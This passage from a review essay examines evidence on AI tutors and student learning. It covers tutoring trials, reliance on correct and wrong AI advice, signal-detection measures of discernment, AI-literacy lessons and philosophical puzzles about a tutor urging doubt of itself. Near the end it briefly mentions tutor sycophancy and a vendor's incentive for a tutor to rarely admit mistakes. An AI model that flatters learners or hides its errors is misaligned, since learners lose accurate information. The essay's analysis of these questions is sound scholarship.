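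The results may differ because the AI replaced practice in some experiments but not in others. In the fraction experiments, students were supposed to learn by doing the problems, so an AI that did the problems for them left them nothing to learn from. A student preparing for an exam from a textbook still has to read and remember, and an AI that explains a hard paragraph helps with both. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI shifted time from writing to reading and searching for information, which fits this explanation. However, the explanation was formed after the experiments, and none of them tested it directly.

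### Tutors in ordinary courses

Experiments of a few minutes or hours cannot show what happens when a school gives students a tutor for a year. Until recently, there was very little evidence on this. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers available by October 2025 and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None was a high-quality causal study of students in American schools.

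*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reports a two-year study of students in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The students were behind in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo available. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which often included other software.

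The students with Khan Academy and Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. For students who took part for the whole second year, the implied gain was 0.14. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the larger figure in his account of the trial, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But both figures measure the combined effect of the exercises and the tutor, and earlier estimates for Khan Academy exercises without AI are about as large. The trial therefore provides no evidence that Khanmigo helped or harmed learning.

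The students made little use of Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% sent it at least one message, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were messages like "idk" or "whats the answer", and 9% had nothing to do with mathematics. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One student, told to look at the rows and columns of a rectangle, asked for the answer because the problem was already marked wrong and trying again seemed pointless.

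Students can't copy answers from Khanmigo because it refuses to give them, but that doesn't make students practise with it. Khan told Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, that the newer version opens by itself after a mistake and works through the problem with the student. Showing the chat window may not be enough. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo when Khan Academy made the window open by default in January 2026.

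This is also a problem for teaching scrutiny, because a student who never opens the chat will not read the tutor's warnings, however good they are.

An AI tutor that steps in after mistakes can help people learn, at least when they are paid adults. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 people to write equations for fencing problems, such as a yard with a gate in one side. After an error, some saw only the correct equation, some also read an explanation, and some had to talk with an AI tutor that asked questions until they found the answer. The tutored group corrected 64% of their errors in the conversation. On a later test with similar questions, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who read explanations. Explanations, even ones about the person's own mistake, did not reliably raise scores more than the correct equation alone. The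 conversations took nearly twice as long, so some of the benefit may come from extra time on the task.

In October 2026, the education researcher Jing Liu (not the Liu who led the fraction experiments) released two studies of other tutors, with opposite results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports both. The favourable study examined Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that can speak through a cartoon avatar of the student's teacher. About 6,000 middle school students in Arizona had access to it in 2025–26. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But the study did not randomly assign how much each student used Goblins, so keen students may have practised more and also done better on the test for other reasons.

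The unfavourable study is much stronger evidence, because it was a randomized trial. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. A randomly chosen half of the 30 instructors added an AI tutor to their courses. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected. Each instructor could set it to answer directly or to act as a tutor.

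In a comparison of sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Grades fell more than twice as much for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for others. Participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The sample of 30 instructors is small, so the true average drop in grades could be much larger or smaller than estimated.

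The loss looks more like the result of missed practice than of false beliefs. Participation fell, and about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11% were for practice or test preparation and under 1% asked for feedback on their own work. The tutor may have given wrong answers, but these figures give no evidence of that. These students may have missed practice without copying anything, because asking the tutor took the place of discussions and quizzes that would have taught them more. Liu, Sweet and colleagues caution that the types of request do not show directly that students let the AI think for them.

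*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a learning gain, which is another reason not to generalize from the Maryland trial to all AI tutors.

### Results that rest on what students report

Much of what people say about students and AI comes from surveys. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites survey results in which 54% of science and engineering students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Liu and colleagues note that earlier evidence on people letting AI think for them came largely from surveys and interviews, including one in which office workers reported making less mental effort. In the Maryland trial, the data on grades and online participation come from records, but the finding that tutor users asked their instructors fewer questions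 comes only from a survey.

Such reports can be badly wrong about learning. In the Turkish experiment, students with the plain chatbot learned the least, but they did not realize that it had made them learn less. Students with the hinting version thought they had done significantly better on the test, but they had not. A survey can still show how students see their own habits, but not whether they learned.

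The second fraction experiment also used self-reports to separate answer-seekers from hint-seekers. The researchers compared these reports with the chat logs only for people who said they had not used the AI, 84% of whom had sent it no messages.

### Ignoring good advice

Students also make mistakes by ignoring correct AI advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 315 conversations between 182 students and ChatGPT during quizzes at Johns Hopkins University in autumn 2023. In their programme, the students normally worked with other students, but ChatGPT replaced these partners for half an hour. The researchers recorded whether ChatGPT's advice was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was right.

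| ChatGPT's advice | Student's response | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | Followed | 65 | 66 |
| Correct and relevant | Not followed | 35 | 46 |
| Wrong | Followed | 17 | 13 |
| Wrong | Not followed | 9 | 17 |

(In the other 47 conversations, the advice was correct but did not address the student's question.)

Students received correct and relevant advice in 212 conversations. They did not follow it in 81 of these, and in 46 of the 81 they got the answer wrong. Only 13 conversations ended with a student following wrong advice to a wrong answer. Under-reliance was the more common failure in this group, mainly because ChatGPT gave far more right advice than wrong, so students had more chances to ignore right advice than to follow wrong advice.

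The students followed 62% of ChatGPT's correct, relevant advice and 54% of its wrong advice. With so few conversations, a difference that small could be chance. On these figures, Zheng and colleagues are too generous when they write that the students did not over-rely on AI. The students were cautious about ChatGPT in general, but the figures don't show that they were good at telling when it was wrong.

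Half of the students who followed good advice from ChatGPT still got the answer wrong. One asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy and received the right one, which divides heat by temperature. She divided 100 by 20, using degrees Celsius when the formula requires kelvins. Another student with the same formula converted the temperature and divided by 293. Nothing ChatGPT told the first student was false, so checking the formula would not have helped her. She needed to know more physics or have a tutor that looked at what she did next.

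These numbers are rough. A language model assigned most of the labels, and it agreed with human experts a little over 85% of the time. Students who followed wrong advice ended up right in 17 of 30 cases, slightly more often than those who followed correct advice, so either some of the labels are wrong or the advice often covered only part of the problem. The students were also new to ChatGPT and had just stopped working with human partners. Students who have used chatbots for years may be more likely to believe them.

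### Which harm scrutiny could reduce

Better checking could prevent many false beliefs. In the statistics course, it could at best have more than doubled learners' accuracy, to the 60 to 66% reached by people whose chatbot made no errors. Li has suggested withholding chatbots until students know the basics of a concept. This would protect novices but also deny help to the students who most need an explanation. A tutor that reliably pointed out its own doubtful claims might be safe to use earlier.

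Checking an AI's answers does much less to prevent lost practice. The AI's answers in the fraction experiments were right, so a participant with perfect judgement would have accepted them all, and if she had copied them, she would have missed as much practice as anyone else who did. The same is true of the Maryland students who skipped discussions and quizzes, if the tutor's answers were good. A more accurate tutor would not help them, and might make copying more tempting.

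Scrutiny can still help indirectly when checking an answer is itself practice. A student who works out a fraction by hand to see whether the AI was right has done the exercise, whereas looking up the answer in the back of the book would check it equally well without giving her any practice. The same idea underlies the suggestion that faulty feedback made mathematics learners think harder, as well as exercises in which students look for errors. But checking by hand takes as long as doing the problem, so a student who wanted to avoid the problem has little reason to check, especially after the AI has given twenty correct answers in a row.

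A more direct remedy is to ask students for an attempt before helping them. This makes them practise and gives them their own answer to compare with the tutor's, which the novices in the statistics course often lacked. The fencing experiment supports this approach, but students who had to read before using an AI tutor did worse than those with free access. A tutor probably should not make people wait for help when they are only trying to understand a text.

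A tutor could therefore get learners to accept every right answer and reject every wrong one without teaching them anything else. An evaluation of such a tutor also has to test what learners can do once they no longer have it.

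## Discernment and general distrust are different results

Suppose a teacher gives a lesson on the mistakes AI tutors make, and her pupils afterwards accept fewer wrong answers. The lesson may have made them better at recognising wrong answers, or only more suspicious of every answer. To find out which, she also has to count how many right answers they still accept.

Discernment is how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones. Response bias is a person's overall readiness to accept outputs, whether right or wrong. A lesson in scrutiny should raise discernment. If it only makes learners less ready to accept outputs, it reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

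### Measuring the two separately

Psychologists separate discernment from response bias with signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain it with news headlines, and the same reasoning works for a tutor's answers. Right answers seem more plausible to the learner on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the two kinds overlap. She accepts any answer that seems plausible enough to pass her cut-off. The less the right and wrong answers overlap in her mind, the better her discernment. Her response bias depends on where she puts the cut-off.

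Two rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that she accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. F is therefore her rate of over-reliance, and 1 − H is her rate of under-reliance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to people who receive advice from AI:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

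c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. d′ ("d-prime") measures discernment. It is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and it increases with the ability to tell them apart. c measures response bias. It is negative for someone inclined to accept answers, positive for someone inclined to reject them, and 0 for someone inclined to neither.

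Subtracting F from H is simpler, but the difference changes with the cut-off. A learner with a d′ of 1 and no response bias accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. If she becomes much stricter (c = 1) but her d′ stays the same, she accepts 31% and 7%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) warn of the same problem in misinformation research, where differences between average ratings have led researchers to report better discernment when people had only changed their cut-offs.

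The formulas assume that plausibility varies as much among right answers as among wrong ones. Where this is false, d′ partly depends on response bias. The formulas also fail for a learner who accepts everything, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half an acceptance to the count and one answer to the total, so four acceptances out of four become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With only four answers of each kind, one changed decision alters a learner's score substantially, so short tests measure groups more reliably than individuals.

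### A lesson that teaches distrust

Imagine that before a lesson on AI mistakes, learners accept 85% of a tutor's right answers and 52% of its wrong ones. Afterwards they accept 70% and 37%. These figures are invented, but they resemble results from a real classroom text described below. The calculation for discernment is

before: d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.52) = 1.036 − 0.050 ≈ 0.99

after: d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.37) = 0.524 − (−0.332) ≈ 0.86.

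| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 85% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 52% | 37% |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.54 | −0.10 |
| Correct decisions if half of the answers are right | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Correct decisions if 95% of the answers are right | 83% | 70% |

The learners fell for far fewer errors after the lesson because their cut-off for accepting an answer became stricter. They discern no better than before, and by d′ slightly worse, so someone who looked only at the second row would wrongly call the lesson a success.

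The last two rows depend on how often the tutor is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, the share of correct decisions is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). When half of the answers are right, the lesson doesn't change the share of correct decisions, because learners gain 15 points on the wrong answers and lose 15 on the right ones. When 95% are right, the lesson stops learners from accepting seven or eight wrong answers out of every 1,000 answers, but makes them reject about 142 more right ones. The lesson would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nineteen times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be so for some errors, such as a wrong dose in a nursing course, but it is hard to believe for most homework.

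Blanket distrust therefore does more harm as tutors improve. A warning that suited the chatbots of 2023 could do harm with a better model, even if learners respond to the warning in the same way.

The effect also makes experiments harder to interpret. Pitts and colleagues found that students who ended up trusting the chatbot less tended to have relied on it more appropriately (a correlation of −0.30). But six of the 14 suggestions in that experiment were wrong, so distrust helped much more than it would with a tutor that gets one answer in twenty wrong.

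The share of correct decisions can also reward a learner for accepting everything. If the tutor is right 95% of the time, such a learner decides correctly 95% of the time, which beats both columns of the table. A learner who catches 63% of the errors would have to accept about 97% of the right answers to do better, which requires a d′ of about 2.2. Few beginners will discern that well unaided. This is a good reason to report d′ and c as well as the share of correct decisions. Used alone, that share would favour a tutor that trained its learners to believe it. Real learners can also check a doubtful answer before rejecting it, though whether the check is worth the time is a separate question.

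Berger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about response bias. If a person and an AI are equally accurate, she should lean towards neither accepting nor rejecting its advice. The more the AI outperforms her, the more she gains by accepting its advice, and the reverse holds when she is more accurate. A novice with a good tutor should usually lean towards acceptance.

People sometimes take too little of an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, hotel reviews, suspected deepfakes and other material with AI advice. They looked only at cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's judgement 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people discerned poorly and were also too reluctant to change their minds, given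 that the AI was right in 77% of all cases. For the hotel reviews, where people had to spot fakes, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so taking more of the advice would have helped a great deal.

A learner without an answer of her own has nothing to defend, so she may well be more accepting than the people in these data. Still, a teacher shouldn't assume that every class needs more doubt. The students at Johns Hopkins who ignored much of ChatGPT's good advice needed better discernment, and a lecture on hallucination would probably have made them ignore more of it.

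### A short text and a two-hour workshop

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson that consisted only of a text to read. They gave eight mathematical puzzles designed for 7th and 8th graders to 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. The pupils could either use that solution or choose from four other answers.

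Beforehand, 19 randomly chosen pupils spent a little over four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it sensibly. The text included screenshots of real errors. The other 17 pupils read only a general introduction to ChatGPT.

Across both groups, the pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong solutions. Some of the mistakes were glaring. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils used that answer.

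| | General introduction | Text on AI's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Discernment (d′), from the group averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Response bias (c), from the group averages | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The text did not significantly reduce over-reliance, but it significantly increased under-reliance, from 19% to 37%. Puppart and Aru did not calculate d′, and a value calculated from the averages of such small groups is too rough to establish that the text damaged the pupils' discernment. These figures also provide no evidence that the text improved it.

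Puppart and Aru find the rise in under-reliance hard to explain. They doubt that the text simply made pupils distrust ChatGPT, because pupils would then have rejected more of the wrong solutions too. But 36 people are too few to support this argument. Pupils who read the text accepted wrong solutions about 7 points less often, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 27 points less to 13 points more. The text may therefore have lowered acceptance of right and wrong solutions by the same amount, as in the invented example.

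The time pupils took to decide supports the same conclusion, since longer times went with more rejection of both right and wrong solutions. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru connect with slow, analytical thinking, but pupils who spent longer on the right solutions also rejected more of them (0.35). Perhaps the pupils who distrusted ChatGPT were slower because they were trying to solve the puzzles themselves.

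Pupils who rejected a wrong solution usually did not go on to choose the right one. In 47 of the 69 cases where they rejected a wrong solution, they then chose another wrong answer.

The project set a sensible standard for success in advance. According to Puppart (2025), in *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, an Estonian student thesis on the same experiment, the text would count as effective only if pupils who read it accepted fewer wrong solutions and did not reject more right ones, but it met neither condition.

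A longer and more practical lesson had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail, and discussed common faults in AI answers as a class. Then they practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt to type into the chatbot, predicted whether it would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and rewrote the prompt or asked again if necessary.

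Two days later, the pupils spent 90 minutes on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem. Three prompts were good, and three left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers did not tell the pupils this. The comparison group did the same problems but had not attended the workshop.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
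| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils accepted significantly fewer poor prompts, and the small drop for good prompts could easily be chance. This looks like discernment, but Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′, and the difference (0.53 with the workshop, 0.28 without) was not statistically significant. The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are better evidence. Whether workshop pupils judged an answer correct depended more on the quality of the prompt, as it should, because poor prompts tended to produce poor answers.

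The workshop most clearly affected what pupils did after accepting or rejecting a prompt. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils were about twice as likely as other pupils to ask a follow-up question, and those who asked more tended to give better final answers. Pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt than on those where they kept it, while workshop pupils scored no lower when they replaced one. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on the problems they noticed.

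These results call for caution because the researchers did not assign pupils at random. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and nobody measured how good the pupils were at science beforehand. Of the 162 pupils who started, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems. If the absentees were less keen or less able than their classmates, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

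### What separates the two lessons

The two school studies differ in too many ways to establish that practice works and reading does not. The experiments with simulated life-support systems do support that idea, since people who had seen an aid fail checked it more than people who had only heard a warning.

The most obvious difference is length, but length alone guarantees little. Doctors with twenty hours of AI training still did worse when the advice they received was wrong. The pupils also had different options. An Estonian pupil who doubted a solution could only reject it and pick another answer without ChatGPT's help. A French pupil could keep using the chatbot by improving the prompt or asking again. If Puppart and Aru had allowed follow-up questions, their text might have led pupils to ask more questions instead of rejecting more solutions.

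The pupils were also judging different things. A pupil can spot a poor prompt by comparing it with the problem sheet and seeing what is missing, but she has to follow the reasoning to spot a wrong solution to a puzzle. Clerc and colleagues say their study did not cover checking facts against outside sources or noticing when a chatbot merely agrees with the user. A workshop like theirs might do little to help a learner recognize a false definition of a p-value.

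The results probably also differ because the workshop gave pupils questions to ask about each case. Pupils practised asking whether a prompt fitted the goal and whether the answer met it. Those questions have different answers for good and poor prompts, so asking them can improve discernment. The Estonian text contained tips on using ChatGPT, but its warnings about bad reasoning applied equally to all eight solutions. This explanation seems the most plausible, but it remains a guess until someone randomly assigns pupils to a text or a practical lesson of equal length and tests them all on the same tasks, including some with correct AI answers.

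### The dispute over misinformation training

Researchers who train people to spot false news have argued for years about whether their training improves discernment or spreads distrust. Much of the argument concerns *Bad News*, a free online game with more than a million players. Players pose as fake news producers and win followers by using six techniques, such as impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. The game's designers call this method psychological inoculation because they expect a weak dose of manipulation to help people resist the real thing, as a vaccine helps people resist a disease.

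An early paper, *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), reported that players rated misleading headlines as less reliable after playing the game *Bad News*, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that participants had also rated some true headlines, but the paper left those ratings out. They reanalysed the data from this and four other studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*.

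Participants in these studies rated headlines on a seven-point scale, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could calculate H and F using each point on the scale as a cut-off. Plotting H against F gives a curve, and the area under it measures discernment from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). This method avoids some of the assumptions behind d′. For the players in Basol and colleagues' experiment, the area went from 0.73 before the game to 0.75 after it, a change well within chance, but they became clearly more inclined to rate both kinds of headline as unreliable. Across the five studies, players' discernment improved by only 0.08 standard deviations more than that of control groups, which was not a significant difference. Their response bias moved towards rejection by 0.41 standard deviations more than that of control groups, which was a significant difference.

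Other kinds of training raise the same worry. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. These reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

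Inoculation researchers replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the result a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the 2025 paper, also worked on the original studies of *Bad News*, so he has a position to defend, but so do the critics.

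In *Re-examining the bad news game*, the critics (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) followed up, with their own experiment, an Indian study in which *Bad News* had improved discernment by an unusually large 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study saw the two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set may simply have been easier. The critics reversed the order for about half of their 150 Indian participants. Discernment, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and response bias did not change significantly either. Their experiment could have missed a small benefit, and each test contained only two true headlines, which is very few for measuring whether people still believe true ones.

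That imbalance matters because a test full of false items may make people suspicious. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the scepticism attributed to training could come from how researchers design their tests. A participant who sees six false headlines out of eight is right to lower her trust during the test. The proportion of false items cannot explain the difference between Puppart and Aru's two groups, since both saw the same four wrong solutions out of eight, but it could well have made both groups more doubtful than they would be at home.

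The larger analysis is a good reason not to assume that all training breeds distrust. But the evidence that *Bad News* in particular improves discernment by a worthwhile amount is weak, because most of the separate experiments found little or no gain. Seabrooke and colleagues add that people see far more true news than false, so even a modest rise in general suspicion could do net harm if millions played the game. Blanket distrust of a good tutor is harmful for the same reason, since most of what the tutor says is correct.

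Practice with feedback may limit general distrust. Seabrooke and colleagues describe an experiment by Leder and others in which 2,558 people played *Bad News* and some then did exercises with feedback. Those who only played became more inclined to reject headlines, by 0.35 standard deviations, and their discernment did not improve. Those who also did the exercises shifted by 0.16 in the same direction, and their discernment improved by 0.06, which Seabrooke and colleagues call negligible.

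## Can a tutor coherently ask learners to doubt it?

A tutor that teaches scrutiny has to tell learners at some point that AI systems make mistakes and that they should check what such systems tell them. The tutor is itself an AI system, so a sharp student may reply that she should then doubt this advice as well. Her objection has five steps:

1. The learner's only reason to doubt AI systems is that the tutor told her to.
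2. The tutor is an AI system.
3. So if she follows the advice, she should doubt the advice.
4. Advice that she should doubt gives her no reason to do anything.
5. So the tutor has given her no reason to doubt AI systems.

The fourth step is the weak one, and whether it holds depends on what the tutor said. Suppose the tutor said, "Nothing I say is reliable." Doubting the tutor then means giving no weight to anything it says, including this warning. The warning may still be true, but the learner would have to find that out from someone else.

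Now suppose the tutor said, "Some of what I say is wrong, and here is how to find out." Doubting this means being less than certain of it. If a learner thinks the tutor is right 95% of the time and applies that figure to the warning, she is still 95% confident that some of its claims are wrong, which is enough reason to check a textbook. If the tutor is less reliable than she thinks, she has even more reason to check.

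The first step also stops being true once the student acts on the advice. If she looks up the definition of a p-value and finds that the tutor got it wrong, she has her own evidence that the tutor makes mistakes and no longer has to take its word for it.

### The preface paradox

It still seems odd for a tutor to make a hundred claims and add that they are not all true. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described the same oddity in the prefaces of academic books. An author believes each statement in his book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one of the statements in this one is false. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

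Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs can be rational even though the whole set is not. He admitted that this may be unwelcome, since the author would have to change his beliefs to make the set rational.

The oddity largely disappears if confidence comes in degrees. If a tutor is 99% sure of each of 100 claims, and any mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The tutor should then be about 63% sure that it has made at least one mistake, which is consistent with being nearly sure of each claim. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, similarly argues that joining uncertain conclusions together is unreliable. Philosophers can still argue about plain belief, which has no degrees, but a tutor doesn't need to settle that question.

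An author who knew which statement was wrong would correct it instead of apologising in the preface for possible errors. A tutor that only suspects a particular claim is wrong can attach a warning to that claim, which is more useful than a general disclaimer.

### Advice to trust someone else

Elga's *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007, later printed in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement*, 2010) raises a more serious problem. Elga imagines that the magazine *Consumer Reports* rates other magazines as well as toasters. It tells readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow *Smart Shopper*, which tells them to buy only toaster Y, so they cannot follow all of its advice. Elga concludes that a fundamental method of forming beliefs, meaning one that no other method governs, cannot consistently recommend a competitor over itself.

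Elga argues against the view that people should always give some ground when a respected adviser disagrees with them. If the adviser disagrees with that very view, its holder has to start giving it up. Elga's solution is to give ground on most subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

A tutor would make the magazine's mistake if it stated flatly that p is the chance that the null hypothesis is true, and also told the student to believe her textbook whenever the two differ. The textbook defines p differently, so she cannot both believe the tutor's definition and defer to the textbook. A warning about that specific claim avoids this because the tutor no longer asks her to believe its definition outright.

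The student also has a way out that a fundamental method lacks, because she was weighing evidence before she met the tutor and can treat the tutor as one source among several. A shopper who treats *Consumer Reports* that way can see that it has contradicted itself and examine the toasters herself. Only a learner who believed everything the tutor said, and had no other standard, would be stuck.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, gives good reasons against the kind of exemption from doubt that Elga's solution might suggest for a tutor's advice about checking. Someone's reasoning about how to respond to disagreement is as fallible as the rest of his reasoning, so he has no right to be certain of the rule he reaches. Elga's argument would also count against kinds of modesty that almost everyone accepts. For example, someone who has thought about a hard question for ten minutes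 should become less confident on learning that many cleverer people studied it at length and independently reached the opposite answer. If enough clever people rejected that principle, it too could require its holder to doubt it.

Christensen admits that a tension remains, but he thinks giving up modesty would be worse. A doctor who realises she is severely short of sleep should become less sure of her diagnosis, even if it is right. By the same reasoning, a tutor's advice on how to check a claim should also be open to checking, since the tutor may recommend a poor source.

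### How a novice can judge an expert

The advice is coherent, then, but a novice may be unable to follow it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree when she cannot judge the truth of much of what they say from her own knowledge. He lists five kinds of indirect evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. Magnus (2025), in *On Trusting Chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

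A novice who cannot follow a debate can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. A language model answers nearly every objection smoothly, so neither sign helps much. But a tutor can break an argument into steps the learner can judge, such as whether a definition contains the word "if".

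**Agreement.** A learner might put the same question to a second chatbot. Goldman compares unhelpful agreement to that of a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes and so add nothing to his word. If advisers X and Y both assert a claim H, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H and H is false).

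If Y repeats X's mistakes as readily as X's correct claims, this ratio is 1 and the agreement is worthless.

Suppose a learner thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of two chatbots endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. One endorsement should make her 90% confident. If the second chatbot's mistakes are independent of the first's, its endorsement should raise her confidence to almost 99%. If it repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes and still confirms 90% of its correct endorsements, her confidence should rise only to 91%. These figures are invented, and how often real models share mistakes would have to be measured. Models trained on much the same text may well share misconceptions, and asking one model twice probably adds little independent evidence.

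In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle about dependent experts is true in general, and thinks the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. But he agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea. A learner can avoid this dispute by paying more attention to disagreement. If two chatbots contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and she has a good reason to look elsewhere.

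Exam results and benchmark scores are the closest thing a model has to a degree. They are evidence that it can answer questions like those in the test, but weaker evidence that an explanation it gives a confused student halfway through a conversation is correct. A school's decision to adopt a tutor is weaker evidence still, since the school may have chosen it for its price.

**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A company that sells a tutor gains nothing if it defines a p-value wrongly, but may gain if it rarely admits mistakes. Sycophancy is a more direct bias, and a learner who knows about it should give little weight to a tutor's agreement after she has pressed for it.

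Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Most people cannot predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether a prediction was right. Learners can similarly check some of a tutor's answers by running a program or having a teacher mark an exercise. A teacher can also test a chatbot on a hundred questions with known answers in an afternoon, whereas a juror cannot collect an expert witness's record. But the record will mostly cover answers that are easy to check, and a good record in arithmetic is weak evidence that a causal explanation is right. The company may also replace the underlying model, and the old record then describes a different system.

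None of the five helps a learner much with a single doubtful sentence. They are better at showing how far to trust a tutor on a whole topic.

Goldman's novices lack the time or ability to become experts before they have to decide, whereas learners are supposed to stop being novices. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a layperson to settle the experts' question herself, because training gives experts an advantage. It becomes more promising for a student as she learns her subject, and a tutor can help her learn faster.

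### Deference and thinking for oneself

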